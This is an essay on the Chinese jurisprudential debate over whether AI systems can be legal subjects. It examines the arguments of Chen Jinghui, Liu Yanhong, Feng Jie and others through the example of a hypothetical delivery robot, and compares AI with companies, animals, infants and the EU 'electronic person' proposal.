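# Chen Jinghui on whether AI can be a legal subject

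## Chen Jinghui and the Chinese debate on AI as a legal subject

A legal subject (法律主体) is an entity that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. Chinese legal scholars have disagreed since about 2017 over whether an AI system could become one and so acquire legal personhood. Chen Jinghui (陈景辉), a philosopher of law, published an article on AI's challenge to law in 2018, when the dispute was at its height. His later article *隐私的价值独特性* ("The Distinctive Value of Privacy", 2022) lists him as a professor at Renmin University Law School in Beijing.

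Suppose a delivery robot runs into a passer-by on the pavement and breaks her ankle, and she wants to sue for the cost of her hospital treatment. She is a natural person, a human being whom the law treats as a legal subject. The delivery company is a legal person (法人), an organisation that the law treats as a legal subject, so it can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. The robot is usually seen as a legal object (法律客体), a thing that legal subjects own, use and are responsible for. She can sue the company for what the robot did, or the manufacturer for a defect in it, but not the robot itself. If the robot were a legal subject, she could sue it, and a court would have to determine what it owns, who represents it and what it could lose.

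### The 2017 plan and the wave of papers

On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, prompted debate on the question by publishing its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which called for clarifying "AI legal subjects" and their rights, duties and responsibilities. The Chinese phrase can mean either that AI should have a defined standing as a subject, or only that the law should make clear who the responsible subjects are where AI is involved. Supporters of a new legal status for AI quoted the line in their favour.

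Many papers followed. Liu Yanhong, then a professor of law at Southeast University, wrote in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in Legal Research on AI", 2019) that output in criminal law surged from 2017, perhaps because of the plan's policy signal. Criminal lawyers concentrated on whether an AI system could be guilty of an offence when it acted outside the range its designers had programmed. Ye Liangfang, in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a Fit Subject of Criminal Responsibility?"), describes two camps and sides with the one that answers no, because the other takes for granted a future "strong" AI with a humanlike mind.

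Scholars across the branches of law gave three main answers. Some would recognise AI as a subject in its own right, in a new category such as the "electronic person" (电子人). Others would keep it an object, however capable it becomes, and hold people and companies responsible for it. A third group would make it a subject by legal fiction (拟制), a rule that treats something as what it is not for a legal purpose, such as compensating the woman with the broken ankle.

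Shi Guanbin (2019), in *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On the Civil Subject Status of AI"), comes close to the legal fiction view without adopting the label. Shi finds no barrier in legal theory to making AI a subject, and denies that doing so would degrade human beings. The practical difficulty is that a defendant without property cannot pay damages. Shi would solve this with a compulsory insurance sum, modelled on a company's registered capital. But Shi sees no urgency, because existing law can still handle the disputes that AI causes, and would base the decision on whether the new status served human interests better.

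Scholars are more deeply divided over whether existing law can cope than over which label to use. If it can, the debate about legal subjects is at best premature. Ma Changshan (2018), in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal Change in the Age of the Intelligent Internet"), argues that it cannot. He describes a "legal revolution" that extends to legal theory, legislation and the work of the courts. In his view, the relation between rights and duties faces fundamental change, and when humans and machines act jointly, conduct and causation take forms that the old rules struggle to cover.

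### Liu Yanhong's charge of false problems

Liu takes nearly the opposite view. She argues that AI has not challenged the foundations of legal theory, and that the only challenge is how to apply familiar knowledge in new settings. She therefore thinks much of the new research addresses false problems, and she suspects some of the researchers of chasing citations.

Her first complaint is that scholars misuse the word "AI" because they keep confusing automation, where a machine repeats a process, with autonomy, where it makes its own choices. Papers often opened with the death of a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany in 2015, which became known as the first killing by a robot. Liu considers it an ordinary industrial accident in which something triggered the automatic routine of a machine that could not think. She remarks that, by the same logic, the law of AI would cover every tractor that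 has injured a farmer. Articles in leading journals had even classed theft from cash machines as an AI issue, although China's first cash machine went into service in 1987.

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia gave citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid robot. Some Chinese scholars treated this as a test that any theory of legal personhood had to pass, and people seriously asked whether dismantling Sophia would be murder. Liu calls the personhood question that grew out of Sophia a pseudo-problem. She argues that the citizenship was a publicity stunt and that the robot's novelty lay in its face and body, with little understanding behind them. She also considers copyright in machine-made writing a pseudo-problem. A program that assembles a poem from a word list has no love or loneliness to express, so in her view there is no work and no author.

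Chen also presents a dilemma to anyone who thinks the question of AI's legal status is urgent. If they mean existing AI, it poses only a slight challenge to law, which a legal system centred on human beings can absorb. If they mean strong AI, they are legislating for something that does not yet exist and might not accept their laws, since a species more intelligent than its makers may see no reason to follow rules written by today's lawyers.

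The dilemma leaves out intermediate cases, and technology has since produced some. AI agents (智能体), systems that take actions such as sending messages or placing orders on a user's behalf, can choose their own steps through a long task, unlike cash machines. They can cause losses whether or not they have a will or a mind. Liu's examples from 2019 are a poor guide to such systems. Shi's insurance scheme suits them rather better because it pays victims without requiring a theory of what goes on inside the machine.

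Liu's argument from legal doctrine has worn much better. By doctrine (法教义学) she means the patient work of keeping legal rules and concepts consistent with one another, and she accuses her colleagues of dropping it in favour of quick policy fixes. Grant an AI system copyright, she says, and see what follows:

- When the developer takes the system's output for itself, can the system sue for the right to publish it, or for the right to be named as author?
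- Which systems qualify, given how many kinds there are?
- Does a developer need the system's consent before deleting or rewriting part of its program?
- Can anyone still own it?

Duties are no easier to assign to AI, because insurance or a compensation fund, the usual proposals, would pay out human money, so the liability would still be human. Shi's comparison with registered capital partly answers this objection, since a company's first money also comes from people. Liu also replies, in a footnote about corporate crime, that a company's will is the will of the people who run it, so the law's acceptance of companies as subjects does not justify accepting a machine that supposedly acts beyond human control.

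Liu's clearest example is criminal punishment. Proposed penalties for AI include deleting its data, modifying its program and destroying it. Repair shops routinely do all of these to devices without a criminal conviction. Punishment is supposed to hurt and to condemn, but Liu writes that a robot has less feeling than an ant. Technical rules for developers and users could include the same measures without creating a new kind of offender.

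So for Liu the inquiry should start with how new technology changes the care that people owe to others. In the case of the broken ankle, a lawyer following her would ask how the company tested the robot, whether anyone was watching it and what the manufacturer knew, but would not ask about the robot's status. This is a workable starting point, though it assumes that someone was careless, or at least responsible, whenever harm occurs. The approach relies more heavily on that assumption as AI agents choose more of their own steps.

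Her charge against the field has persisted. Song Baozhen and Zhao Qiang (2024), in *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓（2018-2023）*, a survey of Chinese research on digital law, record the criticism that digital law produces "academic bubbles" and trace the criticism to neglect of basic legal theory. In the same year, *数字法学真的来了吗?* ("Has Digital Law Really Arrived?") went further, arguing that digital law is not a genuine academic proposition because its problems are fundamentally technical and an improved version of existing theory can explain them. Sun Jianwei (2026), in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, a study of how law journals have responded to digital law, counts it among the fastest-growing legal disciplines and notes that critics still often call it anti-intellectual.

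The debate over AI's status continued after this. Chen Simin and Cai Chang (2024), in *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定*, argue against civil subject status, partly because anyone can copy an AI system and it has no property of its own. Generative AI then gave supporters of subject status new arguments. Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (2025), in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析*, also reject legal personality for generative systems, but they complain that both sides had mostly weighed usefulness against technical reality and had seldom asked what makes anything a subject.

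### What Chen has written

Liu cites Chen Jinghui's "The Legal Challenge of AI: Where Should We Begin?" (人工智能的法律挑战：应该从哪里开始?), published in 比较法研究, 2018, no. 5. She attaches the citation to the phrase "a challenge to law", in a sentence denying that many of these problems are challenges to law. The citation does not show whether she cites Chen to support her point or to criticize him, where he would begin, or whether he treats legal status as the first question or a secondary one.

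This account of Chen's own reasoning therefore relies on one text, his 2022 privacy article in 环球法律评论 (*Global Law Review*); the 2018 article is known here only through Liu's citation. This evidence is not enough to attribute to him a conclusion on whether AI can be a legal subject. His other articles of the period concern general legal philosophy. They include "Is There a Right to Do Wrong?" (法律科学, 2018), one on whether there can be rights that nobody may give up (清华法学, 2020), and one on the nature of a constitution (中外法学, 2021).

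The privacy article bears on the quarrel between Ma and Liu. After China passed its Personal Information Protection Law in August 2021, specialists tended to say that the task was now to interpret the statute, not to ask why personal information deserves protection. Chen disagrees, arguing that lawyers interpreting the statute must eventually decide whether it belongs to public or private law, and that to do so they must ask why it is needed. It would be circular to answer that personal information is important, so the reason must be some value outside the information, and Chen proposes privacy.

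Here Chen disagrees with Liu, at least about method. She wants scholars to keep to doctrine, while he holds that doctrine cannot exclude the question of what a law is for. Applied to the AI debate, his reasoning would require scholars to name the value that a new kind of legal subject would serve before working out whether it could sue. Chen does not make this argument himself, though Shi's test of human interests is the right kind of answer to the question of value.

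Chen is closer to Liu on novelty. One objection to his account is that privacy must be a modern value, since people began to discuss it only in the 1890s. Chen replies that this confuses the existence of privacy with its invasion. Newspapers and radio, and later cameras and networks, made it easy to learn and remember things about strangers, so people began to notice the value of privacy. He argues that new means of invasion don't make privacy a new value or an "emerging right". A list of new machines would not be enough to persuade someone who reasons this way that technology fundamentally remakes rights and duties, as Ma claims.

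Most of the article argues against the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who claimed in 1975 that the right to privacy is only a cluster of ownership rights over one's things and one's body. Chen considers a man who hacks into a computer and looks at a private photograph. Thomson's premise is that merely knowing something about a person does not invade their privacy, and that only the way of finding it out can. If so, Chen says, the hacking accounts for the whole wrong, and privacy is not a separate value. Most of Thomson's critics accept her premise but try to resist her conclusion. Chen thinks this is hopeless, so he argues against the premise.

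Chen bases his argument on a distinction between two ways of treating a person. Treating me as "me" means responding to my particular record, and the more others know of it, the more their respect depends on my merits and failings. Treating me as "a human being" means giving me the respect due to any human being, whatever my record. Since nobody's record is spotless, full knowledge of it would let the first kind of treatment erode the second. By keeping the details from others, privacy protects the dignity that people have without earning it.

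Opponents of AI personhood could draw on Chen's account of dignity. He treats dignity as a standing that does not depend on merit, so a machine could not earn it however well it performed. But Chen was writing about privacy, and legal subjects do not usually need dignity. A company has rights and duties without it. Opponents who applied his account to the delivery robot would have to show why the robot needs dignity when a company does not.

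## The autonomous robot: what a legal subject must be able to do

Many Chinese opponents of robot personhood base their argument on ability rather than dignity. They say a robot cannot be a legal subject because it cannot do what a legal subject must do. To test this, suppose the delivery robot learns its rounds from experience, picks its own routes and talks to customers in ordinary speech. It tells a pharmacist that it will be back at six for a parcel of medicine, but it does not come. The next day a teenager pulls out its battery while it protests that he has no right to. Did the robot owe the pharmacist anything? Did the teenager wrong the robot, or only its owner?

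Machines rather like this exist. *People's Daily* (2026), in *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* ("When Machines Begin to Think, How Should Humans Live with Them?"), describes OriginF1, a desktop robot at that year's World AI Conference that combines a large model's conversation with perception and displays of emotion. Chen Bin (2026) reported in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* that in September the dean of Tianjin University's AI school said large models now give AI agents understanding, reasoning and task planning. The dean of the university's law school called AI a system that acts on its real surroundings and is no longer just a tool for handling information.

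Chen Jinghui has written about treating the law as a person. In *法律人思维与法律观点* ("Legal Thinking and the Legal Point of View", 2024), he holds that lawyers have no special way of reasoning but must report the law's view of a matter, not their own. If the law has a view, lawyers have to personify it. One of his grounds for this is that the law can claim to be justified. A robot can utter a claim too, as this one did over its battery. But the law, in Chen's sense, owns no property and owes no debts, so his grounds for personifying it are not conditions for holding rights. Other scholars have addressed more directly whether a legal subject needs a will, a grasp of norms or interests of its own.

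### Feng Jie's two conditions

Feng Jie, then a lecturer in law at Tianjin University of Commerce, sets out the conditions in detail in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Legal Status of AI Entities"), published in 东方法学 (*Oriental Law*) in 2019. The argument is Feng's own, and Feng does not cite Chen.

Feng starts from the Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen, for whom "person" is a lawyer's shorthand for a bundle of rights and duties. Even a human being is a person in law only because legal rules make her one, so nothing in the word excludes robots. But rules can guide only those able to respond to them, and Feng derives two conditions for being a legal subject from this. The normative condition is legal qualification, the standing the law grants to hold rights and owe duties. The factual condition is a capacity of will (意志能力). Someone with a right must be aware that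 others owe her something and be able to choose whether to insist on it. Someone under a duty has no such choice, but must be able to think through the consequences of breaking it and adjust her conduct. Slaves had this capacity but lacked legal qualification, because lawmakers refused it to them.

In steps, the case against the robot is this:

1. The law regulates conduct through rights and duties, so a legal subject must be able to exercise rights and perform duties.
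2. Doing so takes a capacity of will, which includes knowing that something ought to be done.
3. A robot detects regularities and consequences, but has no grasp of "ought".
4. A robot therefore lacks the capacity of will that a legal subject needs.
5. Even an entity with that capacity should become a subject only if legal policy favours it, and legal policy finally serves human interests.
6. Giving robots the status would not serve those interests.
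7. Robots therefore neither can nor should be legal subjects.

Feng's argument draws on will, understanding of norms and the purpose of law. Moral status plays only a small part, since Feng says that robots lack a will with moral significance but does not ask whether anyone could wrong a robot. The argument is also meant to apply to machines that already exist. Feng uses "strong AI" for systems that derive their own rules from examples, which he considered to be emerging in 2019, while Ye Liangfang uses it for a future machine with a human mind. The delivery robot learned its rounds, so it is strong AI by Feng's definition but not by Ye's.

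Some writers would give such a machine "quasi-personhood", with a few rights and duties. Feng answers that an entity either is a legal subject or is not. How many rights it has is a separate question that arises only once it qualifies as a subject.

### Why the robot belongs with the animals

Like Liu Yanhong, Feng rejects the comparison that supporters of robot personhood often draw between robots and companies, which are legal subjects without minds. The reason is that people make up a company and act for it, so the law can attribute their acts to it. The people who make a robot are not its members, and nobody acts on its behalf. It acts by its own "will", a word Feng puts in quotation marks. If the law attributes anything here, it attributes the robot's conduct to the human responsible for it, much as an owner is responsible for a dog that bites.

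That puts the robot in the same category as animals, and Feng takes the chimpanzee as the hardest case. Feng grants that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, feel sympathy, mourn dead relatives and cooperate, but they cannot see what an act means under a rule. When a man signs his name, the pen moves the same way whether he is marrying, selling property or vouching for a statement, and only someone who knows the rules can tell which he has done. A chimpanzee beaten for grabbing another's banana learns that grabbing leads to a beating, but not that the banana belonged to the other.

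Feng thinks a robot is in the same position. It has some knowledge of itself, chooses its own way to reach goals, and changes course when a human tells it to stop. But it distinguishes acts only by whether they lead to permission or penalty. Suppose missed collections lower the delivery robot's score, and it starts keeping its appointments. On Feng's account, it has learned that missing a collection lowers its score, but it still does not know that it made a promise.

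The distinction between a regularity and a norm is sound, but Feng cites no study showing that chimpanzees understand only regularities. The banana example doesn't settle the matter either, because how a creature was trained is weak evidence of what it came to understand. Small children also learn about property partly through scolding, and nobody concludes that they will always understand "ought" as a threat of punishment.

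### Infants and people in a coma

Under China's Civil Code, a human being can hold rights from birth until death. A newborn can inherit a flat, although she cannot know that she owns it. The Code separates this capacity for rights (权利能力) from the capacity to act (行为能力). A child under eight lacks the capacity to act, so a guardian acts for her. A man in a coma keeps his house and his claim against the driver who hit him, and his guardian can sue.

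Neither of them has the capacity of will that Feng describes. If every legal subject must have it, both are objects, which no modern legal system accepts. Feng discusses neither case, but comes closest when comparing those who act for a company with an agent who acts for a person without capacity. The comparison suggests the reply that a guardian supplies the will. But if a guardian's will is enough, the law could provide for the robot in the same way, by appointing somebody to act for it. Feng points out that no human now stands in this relation to a robot, but that is no reason against creating such a relation. It makes little difference that the robot acts by itself, since toddlers also act by themselves and still have guardians.

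One could reply by considering a person's whole life rather than a single moment. The infant will acquire a will, and the man in the coma had one and may recover it. But this reply leaves out a child whose brain injury is so severe that she will never understand a rule, and she too is a legal subject. The reply is also awkward to use against a robot that learns, because its makers may expect a later version to have the abilities it lacks now.

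Some legal theorists base rights on interests rather than will. An infant can have rights because she has interests that rights can protect, such as not going hungry. On this view, the robot's fluent protest about its battery gives it no claim to rights unless things can go well or badly for it. Chimpanzees clearly have interests, however, so anyone who argues this way must either accept them as legal subjects or add a further condition.

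On animals, Feng replies that the law can protect a thing without giving it rights. The German constitution obliges the state to protect animals, and Chinese criminal law punishes people who smash property without giving the property rights. Feng adds that a New York court refused to release two chimpanzees in 2015 because they could not bear legal duties. But newborns cannot perform duties either, and nobody proposes that the law protect them as objects, though in principle it could. Something other than the ability to perform duties must therefore distinguish newborns from animals.

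The obvious difference is that infants are human. Feng ends by saying that all legal institutions exist for the sake of human beings, which is a reason to count every human as a legal subject, whatever their abilities. Li, Bai and Xiong exclude generative AI from being a legal subject on a similar humanist ground. Chen's account of dignity would also fit this reasoning.

I think this is the best reply, but it means Feng can no longer claim that robot personhood is impossible. If an infant is a legal subject without having a will, then a robot can't be excluded for lacking one. It is excluded because of a judgement that its personhood would do people no good, and a legislature could revise that judgement. The reply also explains why humans come first better than it explains why only humans may be legal subjects.

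### Bounded reason and a guardian for the robot

Two articles from 2024 argue that robots could be legal subjects. *有限理性存在者* ("Beings of Bounded Rationality") argues that a being with limited reason can hold rights. Its test is a "counterfactual" causal ability, which usually means the ability to work out what would have happened had one acted differently. It holds that robots with this ability could be included in the existing theory of right-holders, at different tiers set by human dignity and legal need.

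Feng already accepts something close to this test. Feng's duty-bearer must think through the consequences of a breach and adjust, and the delivery robot can do that when it compares being late with being on time. The two articles differ on whether calculating consequences is enough without a grasp of "ought". Human beings often keep promises only to avoid the consequences of breaking them, and that is enough to meet their legal obligations. But someone who could never see any other reason to keep a promise might still not be a full participant in a legal order.

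The other article, *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the Legal Subject Status of AI"), proposes using a legal fiction to treat an AI system as a person of limited capacity for civil conduct. In Chinese law, this class includes children aged eight and over and adults who cannot fully understand what they are doing. They can make small contracts suited to their understanding, but need a guardian's consent for larger ones. The delivery robot's promise to collect a parcel might then bind it, but it would need its guardian's approval to lease a garage.

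Guardianship explains how a robot could take part in legal dealings, but not why it should be a legal subject. A ten-year-old is a subject because she was born, and her limited capacity only determines which transactions she can make alone. A guardian must also act in the ward's interest. If the delivery company is the robot's guardian, it would have to consider what is good for the robot before scrapping it. If nothing is good or bad for the robot, it has no interests to protect, and the guardianship would serve customers and the company instead.

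*人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("The Fictional Legal Subject Status of AI Revisited") also defends a legal fiction, with a supervisor for the AI system, but it more openly justifies the fiction by gains in efficiency and order for human beings. This avoids the puzzle about the ward's interests and makes the robot's mental abilities much less important to the argument.

Criminal law can distinguish committing an act from being responsible for it. A small child, for example, can hit someone without being punishable. Wu Yisen (2025), in *人工智能犯罪归责的行为主体论路径* ("An Acting-Subject Approach to Liability for AI Crimes"), proposes a similar distinction for AI. A system could count as the one who acted, even without the capacity for criminal responsibility, if it had autonomous awareness at the time and its conduct was socially equivalent to a human's. This proposal is hard to fit into Feng's scheme, in which an entity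 either is a subject or isn't.

### What better machines would change

Some arguments against treating robots as legal subjects rest on forecasts about technology, and a few of those forecasts have proved wrong. Ye argued that AI performs well only within single fields and faces an insurmountable bottleneck in moving between them. That premise no longer holds, because the same large model can now draft a contract, write software and plan a delivery round. Ye's other two premises are that AI cannot be conscious, and so cannot have free will, and that it cannot have human feelings, and so cannot take pleasure in crime or feel pain in punishment. Better performance does not refute these, because a machine might do everything a clerk does without feeling anything.

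Feng also relied on what machines could not do in 2019. Feng wrote that a system that assists judges could match the facts of a new case to old ones, but could not see the legal significance of those facts or understand why similar cases should be treated alike. Feng's example came from a 1987 study of computerised sentencing, in which researchers split a criminal record into six elements and a computer listed more than 700 combinations. A current language model can explain the principle of treating similar cases alike and apply it to facts it has not been given before. Feng could reply that the model is still only following regularities, now in how words are used. But then no performance would ever count as understanding, and the premise that machines do not understand would no longer be an empirical finding about robots.

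Feng supports the point with Kurt Gödel's remark that the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine. Gödel argued only that either this is true or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. The remark does not help decide whether a robot can understand a promise.

The American philosopher David Gunkel objects to all tests of this kind. Wang Xie (2026) explains in *该不该给AI发身份证？* ("Should AI Be Given an ID Card?") that Gunkel thinks nobody can check consciousness from outside, and that people make the tests harder whenever machines improve. Waiting for proof is, in his phrase, a decision not to decide. He would look instead at how people and robots deal with each other. The philosopher Vincent Müller replied in 2021 that if relationships confer status, a pencil that somebody cherishes might have moral status too. This reply works against affection as a test, but it doesn't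 answer Gunkel's complaint that the tests keep getting harder. Anyone who requires a legal subject to grasp norms should say in advance what would show that a robot does.

Sun Zhanli (2018), in *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("On the Legal Personality of Intelligent Robots"), accepts that whether AI can be a legal subject may change with the technology. Sun holds that legal personality requires autonomous consciousness and the ability to express intent. Sun treats early AI as a tool, but expects that strong AI may bring robots with a fictional personality or something like it. The proposal for guardianship also appeals to ability, citing in its support AI's powers of understanding and parameter counts approaching the scale of the human brain. The parameter count is a poor reason because it measures a model's size, which doesn't show whether the model understands its obligations.

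Advances in AI weaken other premises less. Chen Simin and Cai Chang object that AI has only technical rationality and remains under human control. The claim about human control weakens as agents act for longer without supervision, but their point about copying does not. If the company loads the delivery robot's software into 500 other robots, each with the same memory of the pharmacist, it is unclear which of them promised to return at six. A lawmaker could tie the duty to one body or one registered copy, but making the robots more intelligent would not settle that choice. The premise that the robot owns nothing is of a different kind, because the law prevents the robot from owning anything.

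Liu Lianjun, in *人工智能法律主體論的法理反思* ("A Jurisprudential Reflection on the Theory of AI as a Legal Subject"), requires a legal subject to have will, self-discipline and purposive existence. A more capable robot might look self-disciplined. But if purposive existence means existing for one's own sake, a robot built to carry parcels would not acquire it by becoming better at that task.

The premise that law serves human interests depends least on ability, because whether a robot's personhood is useful to people need not depend on how well the robot understands promises. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, observes that supporters of AI personality typically argue in instrumental terms too. Feng, however, excludes superintelligence from the argument because its arrival would overturn the moral and legal order and begin humanity's gradual disappearance.

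Pan Weijiang, dean of the law school at Beihang University, does not tie legal status to ability. At a forum in Beijing that *Beijing News* reported in November 2026, he said that a legal subject need not be human, and that the status mainly serves to settle who is responsible, which has no necessary connection with intelligence. He still considers AI personhood premature, and for now would treat AI as an object governed by product liability and rules graded by risk.

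## The company and the electronic person as precedents for AI

Pan Weijiang claims that a legal subject need not be human, and companies are already an example. The delivery company can rent a warehouse, sue a supplier and pay a fine, although it has no mind. Supporters of AI personhood argue that since a legislature can make a legal subject of a company, which has no mind, having a mind is not a condition of the status. In their view, the legislature chooses who or what receives the status, and could choose the robot too.

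Some states have also given a form of personhood to things other than companies. Chesterman lists temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the entire ecosystem of Ecuador. He agrees with the American philosopher John Dewey, who wrote in 1926 that the word "person" means whatever the law makes it mean. Chesterman has little doubt that most legal systems could grant personhood to AI systems, but he does not think the usual arguments show that they should.

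How far the analogy between companies and AI extends depends on why a company is a legal person. On the aggregate theory, the company is a device that lets a group of people deal with outsiders as one party, more cheaply than through separate contracts. This reasoning does not apply to a robot, which is not a group of people. On the fiction theory, a company is a person because the state chooses to treat it as one, and the state could treat AI the same way. Realists hold that an organisation acts in its own right before any law recognises it, so for them the analogy would depend on whether an AI system does too. Chesterman finds the fiction theory closest to what legislatures and courts do.

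### How people act for a company

Feng Jie also calls the company's personality a fiction, but argues that the fiction works only because there are people behind it. Suppose the delivery company's manager signs a lease on a warehouse. Only she has physically done anything, but the company's charter gives her the power to sign, so the law counts her signature as the company's own act, which lawyers call attribution. If the rent goes unpaid, the landlord sues the company, and the manager isn't personally liable.

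Feng traces the company's property, duties and criminal liability back to human beings. The company's property ultimately belongs to its members collectively. The law requires the company to pay its rent, and the charter determines who makes the payment. When a company commits a crime under Chinese law, it pays a fine, and the court punishes the managers and staff directly responsible. Nobody can send a company to prison, so the law imposes on it only liability that can be met with money.

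Feng says the main reason for this arrangement is to limit liability. The company's separate status protects its assets from its owners' personal creditors. It also stops an owner from withdrawing her investment when the business gets into trouble, and normally limits her loss to what she put in. On Feng's two-condition account of legal subjects, the company qualifies because its managers supply the will and these protections serve human interests, which is the reason for granting the status.

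Feng's account describes an ordinary company well, but not every legal person. A charitable foundation has property, a purpose and a board but no members, and a river has no members either. Both still need human beings to act for them, so these examples weaken Feng's point about membership more than the point about attribution. But a guardian could act for a robot in the same way, so Feng's remaining objection is that the status would serve no human purpose.

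### When software runs the company

Attribution becomes harder to explain when the people behind a company do very little. Software at the delivery company might set the prices, order batteries and sign leases electronically, while a single human director reads a monthly report. No human decided to rent the warehouse, but the lease still binds the company because the director put the software to work on its behalf. Chesterman's example is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms make agreements with other algorithms on behalf of the firms that use them. In such cases, though, the human will in Feng's account is only a general decision to let the software run.

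Now suppose the director leaves. Shawn Bayern, an American legal scholar, has argued that loopholes in US business law allow a company with no human members. Someone sets up a limited liability company, adds an AI system as a member and then resigns. Chesterman thinks this requires a "somewhat tortured" reading of the law. If it worked, it would be a problem for Feng's account, because nobody with a will would be acting for the company. The company should then stop being a legal subject, and the landlord would lose the party that owes him rent.

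It would make more sense to prohibit the arrangement, and company law partly does so. Most jurisdictions require directors to be natural persons, though some also allow companies to serve. Directors can usually delegate work to an AI system, but not their ultimate responsibility for managing the business. In 2014 a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a computer program called Vital to its board. Vital was not a board member under Hong Kong law, and the firm's managing partner later conceded that the firm only treated it as one with observer status.

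A company without people would not give supporters of AI personhood quite what they want either, because the legal subject would be the company, not the software. If somebody replaced the software, the company would still hold its lease and owe its debts. A business run by machines can therefore have a name, assets and an address for lawsuits without any decision on the legal status of AI.

### Insurance in place of registered capital

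Supporters still need to say what a new status would add. Chesterman distinguishes two grounds for granting one. The instrumental ground is that the status would be useful, for example by giving an injured person someone to sue. The inherent ground is that the entity deserves the status because of what it is, as human beings do. Advocates of AI personality usually rely on the first, but he notices that their examples often feature machines that people can no longer tell apart from humans. That resemblance might matter if an entity can deserve status, but it has no bearing on whether making the delivery robot a person would help pay for a broken ankle.

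Shi Guanbin regards the company as a tool that people use to make money, and thinks an AI system could likewise become a legal subject while remaining a tool. The robot would have limited legal personality but would still have an owner, who would hold whatever it earned and could spend the money. It would have to be insured before it left the factory, and Shi compares this compulsory insurance to a company's registered capital.

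Under Shi's proposal, the insurance pays first after an accident, followed by the earnings that the owner holds for the robot. Shi chose this order to protect investors. The owner can then insure the robot again. If no insurer will cover it, the robot must stop taking part in civil dealings, and an owner who sends it out uninsured is jointly liable for everything it does.

Suppose the woman with the broken ankle loses 80,000 yuan, the robot's insurance covers 50,000, and the robot's owner holds 10,000 of its earnings. If only the robot is liable, she is 20,000 yuan short. If the robot is an object, she can claim the whole amount from the delivery company or the manufacturer, provided she can prove they are liable. Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译* ("Translating the Rules") that the Supreme People's Court now applies product liability to AI products with a physical form. Shi's scheme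 might get her the first 50,000 yuan with less dispute, but ordinary compulsory insurance could do that too, without capping what she can recover from the company.

Feng Jie makes the same point by comparing the robot to a pet. If a dog owner put some money aside, called it the dog's own property and told a man the dog had bitten that he could claim no more than that, the owner would be avoiding part of the damages. Drivers have to buy insurance even though their cars are not legal subjects. A compensation fund for robot accidents would not require robot personhood either, because the fund itself could be the legal person that pays. Feng allows one possible exception, a robot that could itself profit from its work.

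Shi accepts much of this and considers personhood only one of several workable approaches. A court can protect writing produced with AI by treating it as the work of the person who used the program. Scholars were already debating product liability and special insurance for self-driving cars in 2019, when Shi wrote that none of them seemed to have proposed making the car a person, but Xu Zhongyuan had published such a proposal that year under the name "instrumental personality".

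Feng Jue (not Feng Jie) objects to instrumental personality in *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, a paper on who would fund compensation for self-driving car accidents. Under the proposal at issue, manufacturers, developers and drivers would set up a fund that counts as the car's own assets. Feng Jue thinks that anyone who wants to give a machine a fictional personality because it is useful has the burden of proving that it is necessary and that the means are reasonable. That seems right for an argument that rests entirely on usefulness, and Shi's admission that other solutions exist makes the burden hard to meet.

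### The European Parliament's proposal

The best-known official proposal to make robots legal subjects came from the European Parliament. On 16 February 2017, it adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, addressed to the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation. In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to consider several legal solutions. One was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, a special legal status as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots made autonomous decisions or dealt independently with third parties.

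Parliament asked the Commission to study electronic personhood as an option, but did not make any robot a legal person. Its other suggestions included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Wang Xie gives the vote as 451 to 138, although published counts differ. Shi says Parliament's legal affairs committee advocated the status, which makes the request sound firmer than it was.

Parliament started from the idea that robots' growing autonomy raised the question of whether they fitted existing legal categories. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, calls the claim that robots possess autonomy dubious. Chesterman's objection applies however autonomous the machines are. He thinks lawyers often exaggerate the gaps in liability that an electronic person would fill. Even where a gap exists, the new status would also move liability away from people and companies now legally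 responsible, and give them an incentive to transfer their risks to the machine.

Companies shield their owners in a similar way. The usual justification is that limited liability encourages investment. As safeguards, a company must include a term such as "Ltd" in its name to warn those who deal with it, and a court can sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners pay. Chesterman accepts that courts could develop a similar remedy for AI. But he says that if a human can manipulate an AI system to escape a debt, this suggests the system did not deserve separate personhood.

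In April 2018, 156 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics from 14 countries wrote to the Commission to oppose the idea. According to Wang, they argued that a robot's legal status could not derive from the model of a natural person. The critics mainly worried that manufacturers would use the status to pass responsibility to their robots. The electronic person never came into being.

Fining an electronic person would also be less effective than fining a company. A fine deters a company because its managers stand to lose by it. Chesterman points out that a fine would change an AI system's behaviour only if the system were programmed to maximise economic gain. Like Liu Yanhong, he thinks a dangerous machine can be taken out of use without being made a legal person.

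### The care robot's order

Shortly afterwards, Guo Shaofei (2018), then an associate professor at Henan Normal University in China, defended the idea in *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the 'Electronic Person' as a Legal Subject"). Guo's electronic person is any machine or system, with or without a body, that is built with electronic technology and has features of human intelligence and some autonomy. Guo distinguishes it from the "electronic agent" in American e-commerce legislation, because that agent trades automatically but has no more autonomy than a cash machine.

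Guo gives the example of a care robot that notices household supplies are running low and orders good but expensive replacements. Its client thinks they are not worth the price. Guo says that if the robot is an object, the client bears all the consequences of the purchase, and will then trust the robot less and spend more time checking what it does. If the robot is an electronic person, it can count as the client's legal agent, and the rules on agency will determine whether the client must pay.

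Guo argues that letting electronic persons trade routinely would lower transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding information, bargaining and making sure others keep their side of a deal. Some robots would still place orders so far from normal practice, or from what their users wanted, that the contracts would be invalid or open to cancellation. Guo expects these failures to cost much less than the routine trade would save.

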